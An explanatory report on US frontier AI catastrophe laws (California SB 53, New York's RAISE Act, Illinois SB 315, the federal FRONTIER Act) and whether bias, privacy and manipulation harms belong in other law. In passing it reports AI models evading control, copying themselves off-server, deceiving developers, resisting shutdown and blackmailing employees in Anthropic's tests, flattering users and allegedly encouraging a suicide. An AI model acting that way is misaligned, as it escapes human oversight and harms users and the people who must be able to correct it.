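# Whether frontier AI catastrophe laws should leave rights and societal harms to other bodies of law

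## The dispute and the laws it concerns

Frontier AI laws regulate the most powerful general-purpose AI models. In the United States, the state laws and the main federal bill impose duties only for catastrophes, which they commonly define as death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than a billion dollars of property damage, in a single incident. A user might ask one of these models for help making a pathogen, and an employer might use the same model to rank job applicants, which it does in a way that pushes Black applicants down the list. In California, the first use falls under the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 (SB 53). The statute's text, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists expert-level help with a biological weapon among the catastrophic risks and requires large companies that train such models to publish how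 they test for and reduce those risks. It contains no duty on bias or hiring. An applicant who lost out in the ranking would have to turn to employment discrimination law, which mainly binds the employer.

Legislators, companies and advocates disagree about whether this division is sound. Some of the disagreement is about values, but much of it depends on what the other laws do, whom they bind and who enforces them.

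### Models, developers and deployers

SB 53 defines a foundation model as one trained on broad data, designed for general output, and adaptable to many different tasks. A foundation model counts as a frontier model if its training, including later fine-tuning, took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Using public estimates of training compute, *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier laws by the Washington think tank CSIS, counted three frontier models in May 2026 and about fifteen more just below the threshold. SB 53's heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

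A developer is the organisation that trains a model. A deployer, such as the employer in the hiring example, is an organisation that uses the model or a product built on it. Often a software vendor builds a screening tool on the developer's model and sells it to employers. One company can also fill both roles, as when a developer screens its own applicants with its own model. In SB 53, however, the verb "deploy" means making a model available to outsiders, which developers do.

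Most earlier state AI proposals targeted deployers. MultiState (2025), a firm that tracks state legislation, described SB 53 as unusual because it binds developers.

### Duties before harm and liability after it

A law can try to prevent a harm (*ex ante*) or attach consequences after it happens (*ex post*). SB 53 is mostly *ex ante*. A large developer must write a safety framework, follow it, and publish a summary of its risk assessments before or when it releases a new model. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from its internal use of its models. A developer can break these rules, for example by failing to publish, even if nobody is hurt.

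Discrimination law mostly works in the second way. An employer can use a tool to rank applicants without prior approval. A rejected applicant who learns or suspects that the tool discriminated must then complain and prove a case. But the prospect of paying damages also pushes employers to check their tools beforehand, so the two approaches overlap.

Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, a primer for lawmakers, explain how to choose between prevention and liability. They argue that prevention is more valuable when a harm is irreversible or happens too fast for a remedy to arrive in time. But prevention requires predicting the harm, and because AI has so many applications, the resulting rule may be far too broad. Liability allows the law to develop from actual cases, but only after people have been harmed. They add that liability works badly for people whose individual losses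 are too small to justify a lawsuit, even where the total is large.

These criteria do not fully match the boundary that catastrophe statutes draw. An engineered pandemic is irreversible, but so is an election swung by manipulation, and Curl and Rozenshtein use elections as an example. A biased lending system does damage slowly enough to leave time for a response, but it may also cause the scattered losses that courts tend to miss.

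### Civil rights, privacy and consumer law

The narrow statutes leave other harms to three older bodies of law. Civil rights law forbids discrimination on grounds such as race or sex in certain settings, including employment, housing and credit. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 is the central federal statute on employment discrimination, and it recognises two kinds.

Disparate treatment is intentional discrimination, as when an employer rejects a woman because she is a woman. A disparate impact claim requires no proof of intent. Suppose a model marks down applicants with gaps in their work history, and more women than men have such gaps. A woman who sues must first show that the practice causes a substantial difference in outcomes between the sexes. The employer can then defend the practice as job-related and consistent with business necessity. If that defence succeeds, she can still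 win by showing that the employer refused to adopt an available, less discriminatory alternative. Disparate impact is important for software because a model has no motive for a court to examine, and the employer may not have known what the scores depended on.

Privacy law governs how organisations collect, use and disclose personal information. It can apply to how an AI system is built as well as how it is used. Clearview AI built a facial recognition database from billions of images taken from social media and other sites. People sued under Illinois's biometric privacy statute and other state laws, and the case ended in a $50 million settlement, according to Curl and Rozenshtein. California has also amended its consumer privacy act to clarify that it covers personal information in the output of AI systems.

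Consumer protection law forbids unfair or deceptive business practices, which can include a false claim about a chatbot's safety and perhaps a design that exploits its users. This broad wording makes the law easy to apply to new products, but it also means that much of the law's effect depends on which cases an agency chooses to bring.

The federal government and the states share enforcement. The federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission investigates job discrimination, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices unfair and deceptive practices. States have their own statutes, civil rights agencies and attorneys general, and many of these laws let injured people sue for themselves. Under SB 53, however, only California's Attorney General can seek civil penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation, and the only private individuals who can sue under the act are employees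 whom a developer punishes or silences for reporting catastrophic risks or violations.

Federal law prevails where it conflicts with state law, and Congress can also bar states from legislating on a subject at all. Both are forms of preemption, and every state law on AI is at risk of it. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft of June 2026 that would have preempted state laws for three years.

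### From SB 1047 to the FRONTIER Act

California's SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, was the first of the frontier bills to reach a governor's desk. It would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely and placed duties on operators of computing clusters and on auditors. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public false assurance, because smaller specialised models might be as dangerous. According to CSIS, the bill's definition of harm covered mass casualties, damage of at least $500 million, and other grave harm to public safety and security. The definition did not include bias. SB 1047 differed from its successors mainly in imposing heavier duties, so its defeat is weak evidence about whether a frontier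 law with rights provisions could pass.

Newsom commissioned an expert report, which recommended transparency, and Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, returned with a lighter bill, SB 53. Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* identifies it as the first state statute specifically on the safety and transparency of frontier AI.

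New York followed with the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025. Its final version adopted California's size thresholds but gave developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, where SB 53 ordinarily allows 15 days. Illinois enacted SB 315 in 2026, which, unlike the other two laws, requires outside evaluation of developers. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (October 2026) treats the three laws as a group built on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

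The main federal proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on July 23, 2026. It borrows much of SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk and adds stronger oversight. The largest developers would have to retain a licensed outside body to assess their safety measures continuously, and the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The Act would also stop states from imposing new duties on developers in the field it covers. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes this clause as aimed at the California, New York and Illinois laws.

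Congress has moved slowly. In September 2026, LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. That month, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) recorded that Senate Republicans had blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills.

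European law covers a wider range of risks. Under the EU's AI Act and its accompanying code of practice, developers of the most capable models are expected to consider large-scale manipulation and risks to fundamental rights, as well as weapons and loss of control. CSIS found no American frontier bill that did the same.

### The two positions

Defenders of the narrow position argue that a catastrophe statute should cover only catastrophic risk. They reason that mass-casualty risks call for action before release by the few companies that know what their models can do. Bias, in their view, depends on the setting. The same model may rank nurses fairly and warehouse workers unfairly, and the employer is better placed than the developer to find that out. Civil rights, privacy and consumer law already cover such harms and come with agencies, precedents and remedies. Adding these harms to a frontier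 statute would duplicate those laws and blur the statute's main duties. The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act present its limited target as a strength. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), an announcement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, Representative Scott Franklin praised the bill for reaching only "the handful of companies" at the frontier.

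The broad position is that law on frontier developers must also cover serious harms to rights and to society, because other laws do not reach them. Its supporters point out that a developer's choices about data, training and testing shape every product built on the model. Discrimination law, however, places responsibility mainly on the employer, who may have had no part in those choices and no way to inspect them. Some harms also have no obvious plaintiff. If a widely used model shifted millions of people's political opinions slightly in one direction, no single user could show much of an injury, and the harm would fall far short of 50 deaths or a billion dollars of damage.

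The two camps often conflate whether the law should regulate a harm at all with whether a frontier statute is the right place to do it. In its considered form, the narrow position is that the law should regulate harms such as discrimination, but not through a frontier statute. SB 53 is consistent with this position. The act provides that its duties add to those under other laws and that it limits no existing right or remedy, so it leaves California's discrimination law unchanged. The state also has separate regulations against discrimination by automated hiring systems. Curl and Rozenshtein, who take no side on particular policies, warn lawmakers not to assume that one omnibus "AI" bill could deal with such varied harms, and expect that lawmakers will need many bills.

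SB 53's omission of bias does not show that bias is unregulated, since other laws may cover it. Whether they do is a factual question, and the answer may differ from one harm to another. Other laws might cover an employer who uses a skewed ranking but not the developer whose training choices skewed it. If Congress passed a statute limited to catastrophes and preempted state laws that place other duties on developers, its decision about what to include in that statute would largely determine which duties developers had at all.

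## What catastrophe statutes count as a catastrophe

Most duties in a catastrophe statute depend on its definition of catastrophic risk. Under SB 53, a large developer must address catastrophic risks in its safety framework and summarise its assessments of those risks before a release. The act's ban on misleading statements covers only what a developer claims about catastrophic risks and about following its own framework. The two main exceptions are that a developer must publish a few basic facts about every new frontier model, such as its intended uses, and must report certain incidents even if they kill or injure only one person. Apart from these duties, a developer can disregard a harm outside the definition and still comply with the act.

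The California Legislature defined a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model will materially contribute to mass casualties or a very large loss of property. More than 50 people must die or suffer serious injury, or the damage to property must exceed $1 billion. The harm must also arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

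- gives expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acts without meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision, in a way that is a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which replaced the original text of the RAISE Act, adopts almost the same words. So does the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315).

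All of these elements must be present together. The Future of Privacy Forum's explainer on SB 53 lists the casualty threshold and the three kinds of conduct as alternatives, which makes the act look much broader than it is. A model that might escape its developer's control poses no catastrophic risk in the legal sense unless its escape could also cause mass casualties or a billion-dollar loss. A model that contributed to a thousand deaths by giving bad medical advice would fall outside the definition, because bad advice is not one of the three kinds of conduct.

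### Foreseeable risk and material contribution

None of the three state laws defines "foreseeable" or "material". In ordinary legal usage, a risk is foreseeable if a reasonable person in the developer's position would have anticipated that kind of harm, and material if it is significant enough to affect a decision. Neither word sets a minimum probability. A one-in-ten-thousand chance of a pandemic could well be material because the loss would be so large, but the statutes don't settle the question. In practice the developer makes the first judgment, because SB 53 requires each large developer to describe its own thresholds for deciding when a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk.

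New York's original bill set a stricter standard for likelihood, requiring harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. This would have excluded many low-probability disasters.

The state laws also set no standard for how far a developer must reduce a risk once it has found one. The FRONTIER Act, the bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, does set one, treating mitigation as adequate if the model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of both. This comparison includes benefits of any kind but only catastrophic risks, so it would leave out a model's tendency to discriminate or to leak personal data.

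Material contribution is a looser test than sole or main cause. A terrorist who releases a pathogen is the main cause of the deaths, but a model that guided the terrorist through the hard steps can still have contributed materially. The word "storage" extends the definition to a developer whose poorly guarded model is stolen. The laws exclude harm that a model causes in combination with other software if the model did not contribute materially, which mostly repeats the basic test. New York's law also allows a large developer to argue that another person or factor was responsible.

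### Deaths, injuries and property

Deaths and serious injuries count toward the same threshold, so 30 deaths and 21 serious injuries are enough to meet it. Property damage has a separate threshold, so an incident that killed 40 people and destroyed $900 million of property would meet neither.

None of the laws defines "serious injury". The same statutes use "bodily injury" and "serious physical injury" elsewhere, so a court might infer that "serious injury" also covers psychiatric harm. That reading would matter for chatbots, which rarely injure anyone physically, though the harm would still have to meet the other elements of the definition.

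California and New York both lowered their casualty thresholds to more than 50 people, which widened the definition at a time when most other changes were narrowing it. In July 2025, California's SB 53 required more than 100, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's legislative analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). The original version of New York's law, the New York State Legislature's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)*, required 100 or more.

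Property can be tangible or intangible, so the loss of valuable data may count as well as the loss of buildings. California and New York exclude any fall in the value of equity, and the federal bill does the same in its definition of property. Without this exclusion, the fall in a company's market value after an AI scandal might exceed the billion-dollar threshold by itself.

The earlier California and New York texts referred to damage to "rights in money or property", but the enacted versions mention only property. Stolen money is almost certainly still a loss of property, since listing theft and extortion would make little sense otherwise. Lost wages, missed opportunities and the cost of cleaning up after a data breach are more doubtful.

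### A single incident

The statutes do not define "single incident" either. Security planners use similar measures. A scale from Britain's National Protective Security Authority, for example, describes severe harm as 101 to 1,000 deaths, thousands of casualties or billions of pounds of economic damage, all from a single incident. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), an outside review of a safety argument by Google DeepMind, drew on that scale and the RAISE Act to define severe harm because the company had not defined it. Single-incident measures work well for explosions and outbreaks but are awkward for software that millions of people use, which may do a little harm in each of many conversations.

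The July 2025 version of California's SB 53 covered harm from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", but the enacted version covers only harm from a "single incident". The committee's September 2025 analysis, also titled *SB 53 (Wiener)*, says that amendments had narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns and lists tighter definitions among the changes, but it gives no reason for this deletion. A court could infer that the legislature meant to exclude harm that accumulates over time, or it could decide that one coordinated operation is still a single incident, however many victims it has. SB 53 gives the second reading some support by directing courts to interpret it liberally in line with its purposes.

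The New York office that administers the RAISE Act could settle the point through its power to make rules. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to SB 53 every year, starting by January 1, 2027, but only to the definitions that determine which models and developers the act covers.

### The listed conduct and the exclusions

In the state laws, only the weapons clause covers a model that merely helps a human. It requires "expert-level" help and excludes information that is already publicly accessible in a similar form from a source other than a foundation model. The clause therefore does not cover a model that repeats a recipe from a library book, but it might cover one that diagnoses why a particular batch failed, because no book contains that diagnosis. The federal bill omits "expert-level" and covers any assistance that is not publicly available.

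Under the state definitions, a cyberattack or crime counts only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. Suppose a criminal gang closely directs a model as it writes malicious software that does $2 billion of damage to hospitals. The state definitions probably exclude this attack because of the gang's involvement, unless the model also escaped someone's control. The July version of SB 53 would have covered the attack, since it included assisting in a cyberattack. The federal bill probably covers it too, because it adds "cyber weapon" to the weapons clause, which applies whether or not a human directs the model.

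In July the list of crimes included any serious or violent felony that a model committed with limited human intervention. The enacted list is limited to murder, assault, extortion and theft (including theft by false pretence).

Evading the control of a developer or user is the vaguest item. It requires no crime, and the statutes do not define control or evasion. A model that copied itself to an outside server against its developer's instructions would be a clear example, while a model that gave an answer its developer had tried to prevent is a much weaker one.

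The laws also exclude risks from lawful activity of the federal government. If the armed forces lawfully used a frontier model in an operation that killed more than 50 people, the deaths would not count as a catastrophe. The exclusion does not cover state and local governments.

### What developers must report

The three state laws separately define the events a developer has to report, which they call critical safety incidents. These include harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. They also include loss of control of a model, or unauthorised access to its weights (the numerical parameters that training produces), if it results in death or bodily injury. A single death can be enough in either of these two cases, so the reporting threshold is lower than the threshold for catastrophic risk.

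Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. This is the only reportable event that can occur before anyone is hurt. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) points out that the wording of such a clause determines whether a developer has to report a warning sign. If thieves copied a model's weights but had not yet used them to hurt anyone, the federal bill would require a report but the state laws would not.

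The table compares the July 2025 draft of SB 53 with the three enacted laws and the federal bill. The enacted laws share a column because their definitions have only trivial differences in wording.

| Element | SB 53 draft, July 2025 | California, New York and Illinois as enacted | FRONTIER Act bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths or serious injuries | More than 100 | More than 50 | More than 50 |
| Financial threshold | Over $1 billion in damage to rights in money or property | Over $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property | Same as the state laws |
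| Unit of harm | Single incident, scheme or course of conduct | Single incident | Single incident |
| Help with weapons | Expert-level; chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear | Same as the draft | Any help not publicly available; adds cyber weapons |
| Cyberattacks | Carrying out or assisting | Carrying out, without meaningful human oversight | Same as the state laws, plus help with cyber weapons |
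| Crimes by the model | Extortion, theft, any serious or violent felony | Murder, assault, extortion, theft | Same as the state laws |
| Human role in those crimes | Limited intervention | No meaningful oversight, intervention or supervision | No meaningful oversight or intervention |
| Reporting of stolen weights | Always | Only after death or bodily injury | Always |
| Reporting of lost control | After death, bodily injury or financial damage | Only after death or bodily injury | Always |

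The state laws differ more in timing than in what they cover. California's is the only one in force in early December 2026. New York's amended RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Pozza, Scott and White (2026). Most of the Illinois law takes effect the same day, as Wilson Sonsini (2026) reports, but its framework and audit duties begin a year later. Illinois and New York both give developers 72 hours to report an incident.

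### Five test cases

Hypothetical cases show which elements of the statutes determine whether an outcome counts as a catastrophe. In each case, the model is a frontier model, the statutes cover its developer, and the developer could have foreseen the outcome.

If a hiring screen built on the model denied 80,000 members of a protected group an interview, the case would fall outside the definition because of the kind of harm. Nobody would have died or been injured, and a chance at an interview is not property in any ordinary sense. A lawyer could argue that the applicants lost more than $12,500 each in expected earnings, which would bring the total to over a billion dollars. But wages from a job that an applicant might never have got are hard to describe as lost property. Even if a court accepted that description, the case would still fall outside the definition because discrimination is not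 on the list of crimes.

In the second case, a campaign uses the model to write persuasive messages and shifts an election by 1.5 percentage points. The kind of harm again decides the matter, so even a 15-point shift would fall outside the definition, because an election result is neither a casualty nor property damage. The California committee's September analysis warned that manipulation by chatbots at scale could undermine democratic institutions, and that the risks of bias and privacy violations had already had real effects. The legislature left all three out of the definition, whereas the EU's code of practice treats large-scale manipulation as a systemic risk in its own right.

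Suppose the private conversations of 100 million users leak. If the cause was a badly configured server, the model did none of the listed things. If an unsupervised model broke into the server and published everything in one night, that would be a cyberattack and a single incident. It probably still wouldn't count as a catastrophe, because a loss of privacy is not a death, an injury or an obvious loss of property. The best counterargument is that the conversations are intangible property, and the loss would pass the threshold if each user's conversations were worth just over $10. A court would then have to decide whether people own their conversations in the relevant sense, and whether someone who can still read their own messages has lost them.

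The fourth case assumes that a chatbot contributed to 60 separate suicides over two years, which is enough deaths to meet the threshold. The case still falls outside the statutes because of the single-incident requirement and the list of conduct. The deaths followed different conversations, on different days, with unconnected people. An attorney general could argue that the incident was the release of one defective version of the model, which led to all 60 deaths. Without a definition of "incident" to apply, a court might accept that argument.

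The model would still have to do one of the things the definition lists. Encouraging a suicide is generally a different offence from murder, and the chatbot gave no help with a weapon. The attorney general would have to argue that the chatbot evaded its developer's control when it ignored its safety training, which is a strained reading of "evaded". Restoring the phrase "course of conduct" would solve the problem of the two-year span but not this one. If the same model had given expert-level help with a nerve agent that killed the same number of people, 60, in a railway station, the case would clearly meet the definition.

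In the last case, unsupervised AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little human direction, defraud a million people of $1,200 each. The total of $1.2 billion is over the threshold if stolen money counts as property. The conduct is also on the list, because theft by false pretence means obtaining someone's property by lying to them. The outcome depends on whether the frauds count as one incident.

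There is a good argument that losses to many fraud victims can count as one incident. Very few frauds take a billion dollars from one victim, so if every victim were a separate incident, the words about false pretence would have almost no effect, and courts usually avoid readings that make part of a statute pointless. The counterargument is that California removed "scheme, or course of conduct", the phrase that would have covered such a fraud most clearly. The facts would probably matter more than either argument. If copies of a single agent, all following one plan, cheated a million people over one weekend, that would look like one incident, but two years of frauds by agents that different people had launched would not, even if the losses were the same.

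Human supervision could also take the same $1.2 billion theft outside the definition. If a fraudster started the agents and then reviewed their work every evening, the agents might have meaningful human supervision. The July draft would have been harder to avoid this way because it covered theft that a model carried out with limited human intervention.

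## The argument for a narrow statute

Defenders of the narrow position accept that SB 53 puts no duty on a developer to correct flattery or bias in its models, because they think other laws should deal with such faults. Their argument has five premises:

1. A developer can measure and control catastrophic capabilities before it releases a model, whereas harms to rights depend on how other people use the model.
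2. Damages after the event cannot deter or compensate a catastrophe that costs more than the developer owns, but they can work for ordinary injuries.
3. Existing law already covers the other harms, and using AI is no defence.
4. A long list of risks spreads regulators and safety staff thin.
5. Narrow bills pass and survive in court where broad ones fail.

The first two premises support imposing duties before release to address catastrophes. The third supports handling other harms without such duties, and the last two concern the drawbacks of adding them anyway. The premises come from people with different aims, some of whom would reject the conclusion. Senator Wiener, who wrote SB 53, does not treat the other harms as minor. Discussing the public's fears about AI on the podcast *Scaling Laws* (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Wiener, 2025), he listed algorithmic discrimination, rapid job losses and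 chatbots that push children towards suicide as worries separate from the catastrophic risks in his bill.

### Premise 1: developers can test for catastrophe before release

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, endorsed SB 53 in September 2025. According to KQED's *SF’s Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt* (2025), he described the bill's subject as "a particular subset of the risks", such as large-scale cyberattacks, and said Anthropic already measured them. Its tests of Claude 4 had found the model resisting shutdown and blackmailing employees. A developer can run such tests before any outsider has the model, and delay the release or add safeguards if the results are bad.

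Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that frontier laws should apply to large developers as companies, rather than to particular models or uses. They point out that a model's tendency to deceive arises during training, and that its users can rarely detect it. Regulating users makes little sense if the danger is that the model will defraud them.

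Harms to rights seem to depend more on the setting. Ball and Ramakrishnan criticise a Texas bill, HB 1709, that would have required impact assessments from developers, distributors and many business users of AI for decisions affecting jobs, loans or healthcare. The bill defined a decision so broadly that a small firm advertising a vacancy on social media might have needed an assessment, because the platform's algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement. The developer of a general-purpose model could hardly foresee every such use. But Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that an assessment may be prudent when a bank uses AI to decide on loans, and they leave open whether other harmful uses need new legislation rather than concluding that rights harms belong in other laws.

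Training also shapes bias and flattery, which is a difficulty for the premise. If a developer rewards a model for answers that people like, the model may learn to agree with its users, and it will bring that habit to every product built on it. Developers can test for some of these tendencies too. The estate of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself, sued OpenAI, alleging that its chatbot had encouraged the suicide. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, a review of liability for AI developers, quotes OpenAI's answer to the suit, which said that the company had tested the model's effects on mental health before releasing it. If developers can run such tests, difficulty of measurement cannot be the reason for leaving these tendencies out of a statute.

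Defenders can reply that whether a model's tendency causes harm depends on how the model is used. A developer can swap the names on otherwise identical CVs and compare the scores, but the result may change with the employer's instructions, the pool of applicants and the score needed for an interview. Whether the practice is lawful depends partly on the job. The ability to guide a novice through making a pathogen, by contrast, is dangerous almost anywhere. This reply works well for hiring but poorly for a developer's own chatbot, because there the developer writes the instructions, runs the product and can study the conversations.

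Catastrophic capabilities are also harder to measure than the premise suggests. Representative Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, opposed SB 1047 in a letter published by House Science Committee Democrats (2024). She objected that no standardised tests existed for the "critical harm" on which the bill based liability, and that there was little scientific evidence of mass-casualty risk from advanced models. The second objection is weaker now. Ramakrishnan, who suggested in 2024 that detailed regulation might be premature, now writes that highly dangerous capabilities are emerging. He cites Anthropic's April 2026 announcement that a new model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities in major operating systems and browsers. The first still has some force, since SB 53 prescribes no standard tests.

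The two kinds of harm therefore differ only in degree, and the case for early action on catastrophes depends as much on the danger of waiting as on the quality of the tests. An earlier analysis of SB 53 by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted the International AI Safety Report on this dilemma. Early measures based on thin evidence may prove unnecessary, but waiting for better evidence could make a sudden risk impossible to mitigate.

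### Premise 2: a developer cannot pay for a catastrophe

A company can lose no more than it owns. If its product might cause damage far beyond that amount, the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to take care. Ramakrishnan illustrates the problem with a developer that has $5 billion in assets and a model that might cause $200 billion in damage. The developer can choose among three levels of safety measures, or do nothing.

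The table uses his figures for the cost of each level and the chance of catastrophe. The other columns follow by multiplication, assuming strict liability, which means the developer must pay for any catastrophe, however careful it was.

| Safety measures | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Expected damage to society | Expected loss to developer | Developer's total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million | $100 million |
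| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $50 million | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $25 million | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $5 million | $205 million |

A developer that cared only about money would choose the basic measures. Moving from basic to comprehensive measures would cost it another $190 million and prevent $1.8 billion in expected damage, but would save the developer only $45 million. If the catastrophe happened, the victims would share at most $5 billion, or 2.5 cents for each dollar lost.

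Liability can work better for ordinary injuries. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that a fault in the same developer's chatbot will injure 1,000 people, each with losses of $200,000, for a total of $200 million. Testing that costs $10 million would cut that chance to 10 per cent and the developer's expected damages from $100 million to $20 million, so it is well worth the money. If the injuries happen anyway, the developer can pay every victim in full.

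Some advocates want to use liability for catastrophes as well. *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a model bill from the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, would make frontier developers strictly liable. The group expects this to give developers a powerful incentive to make models safe before release. The table shows how weak that incentive becomes when the damage is 40 times the developer's assets. But the bill also covers events that cost just over $1 billion, and the incentive should work for those because a large developer could afford to pay.

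The narrow position has a problem because catastrophe statutes start at about $1 billion in damage. Developers' limited assets are a reason to impose duties before release for a $200 billion disaster, but only a weak reason to impose them for a $2 billion one. Defenders can answer that precautions have to target the kind of event, because nobody knows in advance how far a pathogen or a cyberattack will spread.

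Ramakrishnan prefers negligence to strict liability. Under negligence, a developer pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, so extra precautions can free it from liability. In his example, if courts treated the advanced measures as reasonable care, the developer would spend $50 million and owe nothing, which is less than the $60 million total for basic measures. If courts required the comprehensive measures, however, the developer would still save money by taking the basic ones and risking bankruptcy. Ramakrishnan accepts that no liability rule fully solves the problem. He adds that a developer already facing a ruinous claim may take on even riskier projects in the hope of earning enough to pay it. He concludes that the law must require developers to investigate and reduce their risks before harm occurs.

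The second half of the premise, on ordinary injuries, also has a weakness. The chatbot example assumed that every injured person would sue and win. If only one in twenty did, testing would lower the developer's expected damages from $5 million to $1 million, which would not justify a $10 million test. The test would pay for itself only if at least one victim in eight recovered full damages. Job applicants may well recover less often than that, since few of them learn how software ranked them.

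Liability can also discourage a company from looking for risks. Ramakrishnan explains that a record of testing may help show that the company took care, but may also prove that it knew of a danger and so expose it to punitive damages. He thinks this problem applies to dangerous products generally but is especially serious for frontier AI, where the public depends on a few companies to discover the risks. On this reasoning, a duty to test might help with ordinary injuries too. Defenders of a narrow statute could propose strengthening liability instead, perhaps through an option Ramakrishnan raises, extra damages for developers that injure people and failed to investigate or disclose the harm.

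### Premise 3: other laws already cover the other harms

Many lawyers argue that the law should be neutral about technology, forbidding a harm whatever tool someone uses to cause it. Lyons (2025) writes in *The Risks of AI-Specific Liability Regimes*, an article for the American Enterprise Institute, that a candidate who loses a job because of his race suffers the same injury whether the cause was a biased supervisor, a faulty spreadsheet or a badly designed algorithm. He praises Utah for providing that the use of AI is no defence to a breach of its consumer protection laws, and the Massachusetts attorney general for explaining how existing laws on consumer protection, discrimination and data security apply to AI.

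He thinks special rules for AI themselves do harm. Fear of lawsuits may stop an employer from using software that is fairer than its managers, and large companies can absorb the cost of compliance more easily than small ones. He adds that software can often be easier to test and correct than people.

Dickinson's *Law Proofing the Future* makes a similar case from older law. Defamation law has never required a human to write the false statement, so defamation by a chatbot is less new than it looks. In 1983 a Georgia court considered a libel claim against a telephone company whose directory had changed a transmission repair shop's slogan from "Get it in gear" to "Get it in rear". Dickinson argues that, by the same logic, a language model's developer is liable if a defective design produced the libel, or if the developer learns of the libel and keeps publishing it. He admits that fault can be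 hard to trace inside a neural network, but courts already have tools for such cases, including a rule that lets them presume carelessness when an accident would not normally happen without it.

Neither author set out to defend catastrophe statutes. Lyons argues against laws like Colorado's, which places duties on organisations that use AI in important decisions. Dickinson doubts the value of most technology-specific legislation, and his reasoning would also count against SB 53, since releasing a pathogen is already a crime whether or not AI helped. Premise 3 therefore needs premise 2 to explain why existing law is enough for discrimination but not for mass murder.

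The rule that AI is no defence also falls short of showing that existing law covers the harm. It stops an employer from blaming its software, but it places no duty on the developer that trained the model. Even general liability law may need to expand. Ramakrishnan urges courts to extend developers' duty of care so that people can recover for economic or emotional injury when a model behaves much as a serious human wrongdoer would. This proposal implies that courts do not already allow all such claims.

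Defenders might say that liability will reach the developer indirectly, because an employer that has to pay for biased rankings will demand better software from its vendor, and the vendor will demand a better model. But the Future of Life Institute describes developers using contracts to shift responsibility onto smaller firms that cannot test or repair the underlying model. Which effect is stronger probably depends on bargaining power, and a small vendor has little against a frontier developer.

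Premise 3, unlike the arithmetic in premise 2, is an empirical claim, so principles about neutral law cannot settle it. It is true of a particular harm only if some law forbids the harm, binds a party that could have prevented it, and has someone able and willing to enforce it. The evidence is whom victims and agencies have sued, under which laws, and with what results. Lyons accepts that existing law may fall short. If AI reveals that the law protects people badly, he writes, "the fault is with the law". That would be a reason to repair the older law, but the harm would not be covered until then.

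### Premise 4: a long list spreads attention thin

Few officials understand frontier AI well. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect officials' time, attention and technical competence to remain scarce, and warn against diluting them. They propose a high threshold for coverage, for example $1 billion a year in spending on advanced AI research, so that regulators can concentrate on a handful of companies. Their argument is about how many firms the law should cover. Defenders of the narrow position have to extend it to how many harms the law should cover, by reasoning that staff who work on bias audits have less time for reports on dangerous capabilities.

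The same distinction applies to Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*. The libertarian think tank uses "narrow" to describe SB 53's size thresholds and its reliance on disclosure instead of approvals. It does not argue that rights harms belong in other laws. But it does worry that the act's quarterly summaries of internal risk could become routine paperwork that obscures useful information. That worry supports premise 4, because requiring reports on many more subjects would presumably make the problem worse.

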